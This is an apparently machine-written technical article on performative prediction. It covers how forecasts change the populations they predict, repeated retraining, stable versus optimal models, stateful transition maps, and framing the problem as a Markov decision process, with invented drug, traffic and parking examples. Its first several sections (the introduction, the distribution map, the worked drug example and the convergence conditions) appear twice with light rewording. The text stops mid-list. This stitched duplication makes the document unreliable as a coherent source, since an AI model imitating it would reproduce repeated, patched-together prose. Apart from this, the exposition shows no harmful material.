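# Long-horizon performative prediction: when forecasting a population becomes a Markov decision problem

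## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and decision problems over time

Prediction is performative when deploying a model changes the data that the model then has to fit. Forecasts about people often have this effect, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, trace the term "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, saying "I apologize" is itself an apology.

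Long-horizon performative prediction studies forecasts that change a population in ways that outlast the forecast itself. A forecaster who cares about next year's accuracy as well as today's then has a reason to consider how today's forecast affects next year's population. The subject draws on the machine-learning theory of performative prediction and the older theory of Markov decision problems, which deals with choices with delayed consequences.

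A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts a small country road will be the fastest way home from a concert, so many drivers take it and the road jams. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, consider a company that estimates how often its drug cures patients. Because of the placebo effect, patients who believe in the drug recover more often, so an optimistic estimate makes itself partly true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that both effects occur in hospitals. A model that flags a patient as likely to return can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return, while a model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

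The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of at least 0, and a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of at most 1, so some forecast must equal the outcome it produces. A forecaster who publishes that number is right, even though publishing it changed the outcome.

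### The distribution map and two kinds of good model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning by adding one object, the distribution map. Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of cases, such as patients with their features and outcomes, and looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model: D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results once θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that it induces itself:

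PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a single case and ℓ is the loss. The model enters this expression twice, through the loss and through the distribution.

The map always gives the same distribution for the same model, whatever model came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) relaxes this assumption with a transition map that also takes the current population as an input.

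Firms that notice their data drifting usually retrain their models. Perdomo and colleagues formalize this as repeated retraining, in which a firm deploys θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), fits the best model θ₁ to those data, deploys θ₁, and continues. This procedure does not account for the effect of the next model on the data. If it converges, it converges to a stable model, which is the best fit to the data it generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts it. Another model might still do better on the data it would itself generate. The model with the lowest performative risk is called the performative optimum, and it need not be stable.

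Optimality is much harder to check than stability. An analyst can confirm that a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, and testing whether refitting changes it. Confirming that the model is optimal requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the population it would create, and data from the current deployment generally don't show this.

### A worked example

Take an invented drug that cures 60% of patients who expect nothing from it and 80% of patients who are certain it will work, with a straight line in between. If the company publishes a forecast cure rate q, the actual cure rate is

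r(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q.

The coefficient 0.2 is the influence of the forecast, α. The company's loss is the squared difference between q and each patient's outcome, scored 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. Tsoy and colleagues split the expected value of this loss into two parts:

expected loss = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (q − r)² is the forecaster's error, and r(1 − r) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true cure rate r. This uncertainty shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. In a fixed population the forecaster cannot change it, but here r depends on q, so the forecast affects it.

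| Forecast q | Actual cure rate r | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.0144 | 0.2016 | 0.2160 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

Retraining leads to the stable forecast of 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. A company that starts at 60% observes a cure rate of 72%, publishes 72%, observes 74.4%, publishes that, observes 74.9%, and continues to approach 75%. The forecast with the lowest loss is 83.3%, which exaggerates the resulting cure rate of 76.7% by almost seven percentage points. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 in error, but raising the cure rate from 75% to 76.7% reduces uncertainty by 0.0086. The formulas behind these figures match the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, in which stable and optimal models coincide only when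 the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

A self-defeating forecast produces the opposite distortion. Suppose the chance of finding a road clear is 0.9 − 0.6q when an app announces a chance of q. Retraining from 90% now overshoots, giving forecasts of 36%, 68% and 49%, and eventually converges on the stable value of about 56%. The forecast with the lowest loss is 54.5%, and the road is then clear 57.3% of the time. This forecast slightly understates the chance of a clear road, which keeps some drivers away and makes the road a little more predictable. The gain is tiny (a loss of 0.2455, against 0.2461 at the stable value), so the incentive to distort can be small.

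### When retraining is good enough

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges. Suppose that changing the model by one unit moves the induced distribution by at most α, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work (probability times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that the loss is strongly convex in θ with constant μ, meaning its curvature is at least μ, and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit change in the model or in the data. If α < μ/L, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most αL/μ. For squared error, μ = L, so the threshold is α = 1. In the drug example, each round multiplies the distance by 0.2.

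For each of these conditions that they remove, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining fails to converge. In one toy case, every outcome is 0 when the forecast is high and 1 when it is low, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Simon's argument does not apply there because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises. They also used a credit-scoring data set to simulate loan applicants who alter their features to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded very strongly. The features came from real records, but Perdomo and colleagues programmed the response, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how real borrowers behave.

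Under similar assumptions, every stable model lies within 2αK/μ of every optimum, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. For the drug, this bound is 0.2 and the actual gap is 0.083. When influence is weak, retraining without looking for the optimum seems justified to me only if the bound is small compared with the errors that matter in the application. The bound grows in proportion to α.

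## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and decision problems over time

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data that the model then has to fit. Forecasts about people often have this property, while weather forecasts don't, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an action instead of describing something. For example, saying "I apologize" is itself an apology.

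Long-horizon performative prediction is about forecasts that change the population they predict, with effects that outlast the forecast itself. A forecaster who cares about accuracy next year as well as today then has a reason to consider how today's forecast will affect next year's population. The subject draws on the machine-learning theory of performative prediction and the older theory of Markov decision problems, which deals with choices that have delayed consequences.

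A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts a small country road will be the fastest way home from a concert. Many drivers follow the prediction, and the road jams. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that estimates how often its drug cures patients. Because of the placebo effect, patients who believe in the drug recover more often, so an optimistic estimate makes itself partly true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that both effects occur in hospitals. A model that flags a patient as likely to return can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return, while a model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient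 dies.

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can be correct if the outcome depends continuously on it. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 produces an outcome of at least 0 and a forecast of 1 produces an outcome of at most 1, so by continuity the outcome must equal the forecast at some value. A forecaster who publishes that value will be correct, even though publishing it changes the outcome.

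### The distribution map and two kinds of good model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning by adding one object, the distribution map. Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of cases, such as patients with their features and outcomes, and looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model: D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results once θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that it induces itself:

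PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a single case and ℓ is the loss. The model enters this expression twice, through the loss and through the distribution.

Under this map, the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever model came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) relaxes this assumption with a transition map that also takes the current population as an input.

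Firms that notice their data drifting usually retrain. In Perdomo and colleagues' formal version, a firm deploys θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), fits the best model θ₁ to those data, deploys θ₁, and repeats. This procedure never accounts for the next model's effect on the data. If it converges, it converges to a stable model, which is the best fit to the data it generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts it. Another model might still do better on the data that it would generate. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, and it need not be stable.

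Checking that a model is stable is much easier than checking that it is optimal. An analyst can check stability by collecting data under the model and testing whether refitting changes it. Checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the population it would create, which generally cannot be learned from data on the current deployment.

### A worked example

Take an invented drug that cures 60% of patients who expect nothing from it and 80% of patients who are certain it will work, with a straight line in between. If the company publishes a forecast cure rate q, and patients believe it, the actual cure rate is

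r(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q.

The coefficient 0.2 is the influence of the forecast, α. The company's loss is the squared difference between q and each patient's outcome, where a cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Tsoy and colleagues split the expected value of this loss into two parts:

expected loss = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (q − r)² is the forecaster's error. The term r(1 − r) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true cure rate r, and it shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. The forecaster cannot change this second term in a fixed population, but can here because r depends on q.

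| Forecast q | Actual cure rate r | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.0144 | 0.2016 | 0.2160 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

Retraining leads to the stable forecast, where forecast and outcome agree. A company that starts by publishing 60% observes a cure rate of 72%, publishes 72%, observes 74.4%, publishes that, observes 74.9%, and closes in on 75%. The loss is lowest, however, at a forecast of 83.3%, which exaggerates the resulting cure rate of 76.7% by almost seven percentage points. Compared with the stable forecast, this adds 0.0044 in error but removes 0.0086 of uncertainty by raising the cure rate from 75% to 76.7%. The arithmetic is the same as in a biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues, where the stable and optimal models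 coincide only if the forecast has no influence.

A self-defeating forecast produces the opposite distortion. Suppose that the chance of finding a road clear is 0.9 − 0.6q when an app announces a chance of q. Retraining from 90% now overshoots, giving successive forecasts of 36%, 68% and 49%, before it converges on the stable value of about 56%. The forecast with the lowest loss is 54.5%, which slightly understates the resulting 57.3% chance that the road is clear. Understating the chance keeps some drivers away and makes the road a little more predictable. This lowers the loss only from 0.2461 to 0.2455, so an incentive to distort can be hardly worth acting on.

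### When retraining is good enough

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges. Suppose that changing the model by one unit moves the induced distribution by at most α in the earth mover's distance, the least work (probability times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that the loss is strongly convex in θ with constant μ, meaning its curvature is at least μ, and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit change in the model or the data. If α < μ/L, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most αL/μ. For the squared error used above, μ = L, so the threshold is α = 1. In the drug example, the distance shrinks by a factor of five per round.

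Without these conditions, retraining can fail. In a toy case from the same paper, every outcome is 0 when the forecast is high and 1 when it is low, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable model exists. Simon's argument does not apply because the outcome changes discontinuously with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation on a credit-scoring data set in which loan applicants alter their features to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded very strongly. The features came from real records, but the researchers programmed the response, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how real borrowers behave.

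Under related assumptions, every stable model lies within 2αK/μ of every optimum, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. For the drug, this bound is 0.2 and the actual gap is 0.083. When the forecast's influence is weak, it is probably fine to retrain and ignore the optimum. But the bound grows in proportion to α, and the optimum can move far while the stable model stays the same. If the cure rate is 0.3 + 0.6q instead, the stable forecast is still 75% and retraining still converges to it, but the performative risk becomes 0.3 − 0.2q², which decreases as q rises to 1. The company therefore minimizes its loss by announcing a certain cure. The drug then cures 90% of patients, and the expected loss is 0.10, against 0.1875 for the accurate forecast of 75%.

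Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reaching a low performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of θ on the population that φ induces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The company can lower Risk(θ, D(φ)) by fitting the population as it stands, which they call learning, and can lower the bracket by moving the population to where the loss is smaller, which they call steering. In the original drug example, a move from 75% to 83.3% gives up some learning, raising the loss on current patients by 0.0069, but steering changes the patients and lowers the loss by 0.0111, for a net reduction of 0.0042.

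### Decision problems over time

Performative risk measures a forecast's error on the population after it has reacted. This suits a drug estimate, which a company can revise only after a slow clinical trial. A traffic app may update so often that its error is measured before drivers have reacted, and Tsoy and colleagues treat this timing as a separate case. If such an app makes only one forecast, the best forecast describes current road conditions. If it will forecast again tomorrow, today's forecast changes the conditions that tomorrow's must describe, so the best forecast today is generally biased. Analysing this trade-off between accuracy today and accuracy later requires a theory of sequential decisions.

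The usual framework is the Markov decision problem, also called a Markov decision process (MDP). The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, a decision maker observes a state s and picks an action a. The action incurs a cost c(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). (The textbook uses rewards to maximize; a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If last month's forecast still affects drivers, the state must include that effect as well as the description of the road.

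A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The horizon H is the number of steps whose costs count, and it may be infinite. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost once for every step of delay, so that the decision maker minimizes the expected value of

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

A decision maker with γ = 0 considers only the present cost and is called "myopic". When γ is close to 1, distant costs count almost as much as immediate ones.

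A cost of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, the same as for ten undiscounted steps, so 1/(1 − γ) is often called the effective horizon. It is only a rule of thumb, because costs beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a cost ten steps away still counts for 35% of its size. Ten steps last ten days for a forecaster who publishes daily and ten years for one who publishes annually, so the same γ can describe very different degrees of patience.

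The Bellman equation turns the long sum into a one-step comparison. Write V(s) for the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the best achievable cost from here is the cost of the best action now plus the discounted best achievable cost from wherever that action leads, averaged over the possibilities. With a finite horizon, V on the left covers H steps and V on the right covers H − 1, and one solves the problem backwards from the end.

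An example adapted from an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the Bellman equation. A workshop can service a machine today at a cost of 1 and pay nothing tomorrow, or skip the service and pay 2 for a repair tomorrow. The same choice returns the day after. A myopic owner, who counts only today's cost, always skips the service. At γ = 0.5 the two options tie. At γ = 0.9 the equation gives V = 5.26 at the moment of choice, V = 4.74 on the day after a service and V = 6.74 on the day of a repair. Servicing therefore costs 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 in total and skipping costs 0.9 × 6.74 = 6.06, so a patient owner services the machine. The two owners face the same machine and prices and differ only in how much weight they give to later costs.

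Once V is known, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally, but V is hard to find. An exact solution requires the transition probabilities, a state that is Markov, and enough computing power. Sutton and Barto concede that these conditions rarely hold in practice. For a forecaster, the transition probabilities would describe how people respond to forecasts, which is seldom known in advance.

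### Reporting a population or managing it

In a Markov decision problem, the reward or loss function defines the task. Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Using forecast loss as the objective can lead to a similar mistake. It rewards honesty in a fixed population, because squared error is smallest at the true rate, but in a population that responds to the forecast it also rewards whatever makes people easier to predict.

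That need not be bad. Tsoy and colleagues note that the exaggerated drug forecast raises the cure rate, though it may also make the most effective drug on the market harder to identify. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, observe that designers sometimes choose a loss to encourage favourable outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however the forecasts influence the data, but shows that they are often undesirable.

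Whether a forecaster with the lowest possible loss reports on the population or manages it depends on how much influence its forecast has. With an influence of 0.2, the drug company mostly reports, though it shades its figure upward. With an influence of 0.6, it forecasts a cure with certainty and relies on the patients' belief to produce much of the effect. Both results are for a single forecast that the population forgets afterwards.

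## Populations whose state carries over between models

In place of the distribution map, which ignores every earlier model, Brown and colleagues use a transition map,

d′ = Tr(d; θ),

where d is the population before the firm deploys θ and d′ is the population after it has reacted. The firm incurs the loss of θ on d′, so this framework scores a model after the response. The map stays the same from round to round, but the firm does not know it. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with loan applicants who can change their finances only so much between one model and the next, so that where they end up depends on where they started.

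### Three kinds of memory

Brown and colleagues give three examples of transition maps. The simplest is geometric decay, in which the new population is a mixture of the old one and the response to the current model:

Tr(d; θ) = βd + (1 − β)D(θ).

The weight β sets how much of the state persists from one round to the next. At β = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary distribution map. At β = 0.8, the original population still makes up 41% of the mixture after four rounds. One interpretation is that a fraction 1 − β of people find out about the current model in each round.

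In another example, k groups of equal size hear about models with different delays. Group 1 reacts to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and so on. The population remembers each model perfectly for k − 1 rounds and then forgets it. The state must record each group's distribution separately, because the pooled population does not show which group will react to which model next.

The third example is a Markov transition, d′ = A_θ d, where the matrix A_θ holds the probabilities of moving between categories under model θ. Suppose that under some recommendation model, 5% of an app's active users lapse each month and 20% of lapsed users return. The share of active users settles at 80%, and any gap from 80% shrinks by a quarter each month. With finitely many categories, geometric decay is a special case of a Markov transition.

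The drug example from the previous section shows what persistence does. Let β = 0.8, so that a forecast q changes the cure rate from r to

r′ = 0.8r + 0.2(0.6 + 0.2q).

If the cure rate starts at 60% and the company publishes 75% every round, the rate rises to 63%, 65.4% and 67.3% in the first three rounds and continues to approach 75%. Without memory, it would reach 75% in one round.

### When a population settles

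To make sure that a population settles, Brown and colleagues limit how strongly the next state can depend on the current one. They call a transition map ε-jointly sensitive if, for any two populations d₁ and d₂ and any two models θ₁ and θ₂,

W(Tr(d₁; θ₁), Tr(d₂; θ₂)) ≤ ε W(d₁, d₂) + ε‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

where W is the earth mover's distance. The same ε limits the effect of the old population and the effect of the model.

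If the model stays fixed, the last term is zero, and two populations that start a distance W apart are at most εW apart after one round, ε²W after two, and so on. If ε is below 1, this distance shrinks to zero, so every starting population converges to the same distribution. This is the model's fixed-point distribution, d_θ, and it does not change as long as the firm keeps θ.

If ε is 1 or more, the population may never settle. For example, if it responds to every model by swapping its zeros and ones, a 30% share of ones becomes 70%, then 30% again, and so on indefinitely.

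### Retraining on a moving population

A population that settles under every fixed model can still run away from a firm that keeps retraining. Brown and colleagues show this with a population in which everybody has the same outcome d, a forecast θ of at least 1, squared loss, and the transition map

Tr(d; θ) = 1 + εd + εθ.

Under squared loss, the best fit to the latest data is θ = d, so retraining gives d′ = 1 + 2εd and multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by 2ε each round. With ε = 0.4 and a starting outcome of 1, the next outcomes are 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and they converge to 5. With ε = 0.6 and the same start, they are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44, and they grow without limit. Retraining converges here only if ε is below 1/2, whereas the condition for populations without memory would allow any ε below 1.

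This happens because effects accumulate. A forecast that the firm keeps in place raises the outcome by εθ in the first round, and part of that increase carries over into the next round, where the forecast adds to it again. Once the population has settled, a one-unit change in the forecast moves the outcome by ε + ε² + ε³ + …, or ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 when ε exceeds 1/2. The forecasts then keep growing even if the firm waits for the population to settle before each retraining. At ε = 0.6, for example, a forecast of 1 leads to a settled outcome of 4, a forecast of 4 leads to 8.5, and a forecast of 8.5 leads to 15.25.

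Brown and colleagues' main theorem turns this into a general condition. If the loss is strongly convex with constant μ and smooth with constant L, and if

ε(1 + L/μ) < 1,

then there is exactly one stable pair, meaning a model and a distribution such that the model keeps the distribution in place and is also the best fit to it. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable pair by at most ε(1 + L/μ). Rearranged, the condition says that ε/(1 − ε) must be below μ/L. This is the old condition for populations without memory, with the accumulated influence ε/(1 − ε) in place of α.

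Because L is never smaller than μ, the theorem requires ε to be below 1/2. Under geometric decay, ε is at least β, so the theorem applies only to populations that lose more than half of their old state every round. This excludes the drug example with β = 0.8, even though retraining converges there. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable forecast of 75% by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so convergence is slow. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its single constant does not distinguish strong persistence from strong influence.

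Persistence can even prevent overshooting. In the traffic example, retraining from 90% overshot the stable forecast of about 56% several times. With β = 0.5, the forecasts fall toward that value without passing it (63%, 57.6%, 56.5%), because drivers no longer all react at once.

When the firm sees only a sample of the population, Brown and colleagues' guarantee requires ε to be half as large, and the sample size it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables recorded for each person. They also acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a real population follows any fixed transition map, let alone to measure the map's sensitivity. They suggest reading the theorem as a conditional statement that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly to the model or to its own past.

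### Groups that hear late

The main theorem doesn't cover the slow-responding groups either. In each round, group 2 takes over the distribution that group 1 had before, so any difference between two populations carries over without shrinking, and no ε below 1 works. Brown and colleagues prove separately that if the groups' common response satisfies the old condition α < μ/L, each new model's distance from the stable one is at most αL/μ times the average distance of the last k models. Since αL/μ is below 1, retraining converges to the stable model.

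A firm could instead wait k rounds for all the groups to catch up before retraining. Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules in a simulation of loan applicants. They made three copies, one for each group, of a credit data set with 18,357 people. Applicants could shift some of their features to look less risky, but this did not change whether they would default. They ran 300 rounds at response strengths of 1, 25 and 75.

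- Retraining every round converged in less elapsed time at every strength.
- Retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings at strengths 1 and 25.
- At strengths 1 and 25, both schedules reached high accuracy long before the models stopped changing. At strength 75, accuracy rose much more slowly when the firm waited.

The researchers expected that waiting to retrain would also be fairer to the groups that get information late. At strength 25, over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the firm retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The difference between the schedules is too small to show that either is fairer, and the gap between the groups closed in later rounds. The simulation extends the one by Perdomo and colleagues and has the same limitation, which is that the population's response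 is programmed.

### The best fixed model

A stable pair need not have a low loss. To define an optimum, Brown and colleagues imagine that the firm deploys one model forever and measure the model's loss on the population that has settled under it:

long-run loss of θ = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from d_θ.

The best fixed model is the one with the lowest long-run loss, which is the performative risk from the previous section with the settled population in place of D(θ). This definition requires that, under each fixed model, the population settles in the same state from any start. Otherwise the long-run loss would depend on the starting population.

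In the runaway example with ε = 0.6, no stable pair exists, but the best fixed model is the lowest allowed forecast, θ = 1. It leads to an outcome of 4, so the forecast is poor, but its error stays at 3. If a firm instead retrains every round from a starting outcome of 1, its error exceeds 3 from the seventh round on and keeps growing.

If a stable pair exists and sensitivity is low, the best fixed model is close to the stable one. Brown and colleagues show that the earlier bound on the distance, 2αK/μ, still holds with α replaced by ε/(1 − ε).

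Under geometric decay, the population settles at D(θ) for any β, so persistence does not affect which fixed model is best. The drug company's best fixed forecast is 83.3% whether patients forget old forecasts overnight or over ten years.

The best fixed model is hard to find because the firm never directly observes a settled population. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a method in which the firm holds a decision fixed for several rounds so that the population nearly settles, estimates which direction would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Under geometric decay, only βⁿ of the old state remains after n rounds, so in theory the waiting adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of rounds that the same methods need on a population without memory.

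Waiting for the population to settle can take years in practice. Ray and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on data from a San Francisco pilot that adjusted parking prices to keep streets 60–80% full. A price is a decision rather than a forecast, but the mathematics is the same. For one block near Fisherman's Wharf, they estimated that an extra dollar per hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points, and that 95.9% of the old state carries over each week. The city held each price for eight weeks, after which 72% of the old state remains at that rate. It takes about 110 weeks to fall to 1%. The researchers therefore chose shorter waits than their theorems require. Their algorithms still reached the 70% occupancy target in the simulation, with lower prices than the city's. The city's prices left the block far from the target.

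I would not put much weight on that comparison with the city, because the simulated drivers follow a straight line that the researchers fitted to occupancy and price at the start and end of the pilot. On another block, occupancy rose with price along the fitted line, which suggests the line captured more than the effect of price.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid the wait by extrapolating. They assume that a few numbers describe the population, such as the averages of its features. From recent rounds, the firm estimates how much those numbers respond to a change in the model (call this a) and how much they carry over from the previous round (call this b). The long-run effect of the model is then

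a + ba + b²a + … = a/(1 − b).

In the drug example, a = 0.04 and b = 0.8, so the long-run effect is 0.04/(1 − 0.8) = 0.2, which is the full influence of the forecast. The company adds small random changes to its model over a few rounds so that it can estimate a and b from the data, without waiting for patients' beliefs to settle. It then uses the estimated long-run effect to step towards a lower long-run loss.

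Izzo and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce the long-run loss. In their simplest simulation, the population needed 64 rounds to lose 99% of its old state, and the method still came close to the optimum within 50 deployments. In a simulation of spammers who adapt to a filter, it found the optimum in six deployments, while ordinary retraining ended with a loss about 10% higher. All these tests use invented responses. For a real population with high persistence, a small error in b could also cause a large error in the estimated long-run effect, because the formula divides by 1 − b. If b is really 0.95 and the firm estimates 0.97, it overstates the long-run effect by two thirds.

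### Arbitrary dependence on the past

All of these results require a population that reacts smoothly to changes in the model, but many institutions act on cutoffs. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, a tiny change in the model can change whether a student gets help.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the population in each round depend in any way on all the models so far. They study "no-regret" online algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds ends up no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that such algorithms produce a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the populations that actually arose.

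When the loss is strongly convex, one such algorithm is retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round. In the toy case from the previous section, where retraining on the latest data makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, retraining on all past data brings them towards 1/2.

The weakness of this guarantee is that it compares models only on the populations that the deployed models created, not on those that a rival model would have created. In the version of the drug example with an influence of 0.6, a company that forecasts 75% every round has a stable sequence, although forecasting 100% would eventually almost halve its loss. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can even have the highest possible performative risk.

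### When accuracy decides who stays

In the models discussed so far, the same people stay in the population and change their behaviour. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study a population that changes because people join and leave. Each group of users has a fixed distribution of features and outcomes, and the state is each group's share of the population. A group grows when it receives more accurate predictions than others and shrinks when it receives less accurate ones.

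Suppose first that the firm trains a model once and never updates it. The group with the highest accuracy gradually comes to dominate the population. Overall accuracy rises, even though the model has not improved, because the users who were hard to predict have left.

Retraining does not generally prevent this. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the firm always deploys the most accurate model for the current mix of users, every stable end state contains a single group. Any one model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, so it changes linearly with those shares. The accuracy of the best model is the highest of many such lines, which makes a curve that bends upwards and peaks at the ends, where one group makes up the whole population. The population moves up this curve over time. A mixed population can be in balance,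 but a small disturbance moves it towards one end or the other. With two groups, both ends can be stable, and the initial shares then determine which one the population reaches.

Imperfect learning can change the outcome. In one experiment, Saig and Rosenfeld trained an overparameterized network on handwritten digits from two groups. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd, and 20% of each group's more common digits had wrong labels. The network partly memorized the wrong labels, so each group benefited from the other's presence, and the two coexisted stably at 80.4% accuracy.

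In another experiment, one group consisted of ordinary photographs and the other of their mirror images. A mixed population gave 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for either group alone, but the mixture was unstable. The researchers stabilized it by training the model as if the group that had grown too large were too small. This is a simple form of steering, because it gives up the best fit to current users in order to change who the later users will be. The researchers simulated the growth of the groups in both experiments. Their theorems cover only the eventual outcome, not how quickly a group would disappear, and leave out any outside reason for people to join or stay.

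### Losses on the way

None of these papers chooses models by the total loss they lead to over time. The best fixed model is judged only by its loss after the population has settled. Ray and colleagues say they do not minimize accumulated loss, and Izzo and colleagues leave total loss to future work. Farina and Perdomo do average losses over rounds, but they hold the populations fixed when they compare models, so the comparison ignores any reduction in later losses that a model causes by changing the populations.

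The omission matters whenever a population changes slowly. Suppose the drug company has settled at its stable forecast of 75%, with a loss of 0.1875 per round, and that β = 0.8. It now switches to the best fixed forecast of 83.3%. Patients have hardly reacted after one round, so the cure rate is only 75.3% and the loss rises to 0.1922. The loss first falls below 0.1875 in the fifth round, and the company does not make up for the higher early losses until the tenth. If it plans to withdraw the drug after nine rounds, it would do better to stay at 75%.

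## From one-step risk to a Markov decision problem

The drug company has to add up its losses over all nine rounds to see that it should stay at 75%. A firm that minimizes such a total faces a Markov decision problem.

### States, actions and the Bellman equation

Write dₜ for the population just before the firm deploys its model in round t. The decision problem has four parts:

- The state is the population distribution dₜ.
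- The action is the deployed model θₜ.
- The transition is dₜ₊₁ = Tr(dₜ; θₜ).
- The cost c(dₜ, θₜ) is the expected loss of θₜ in that round.

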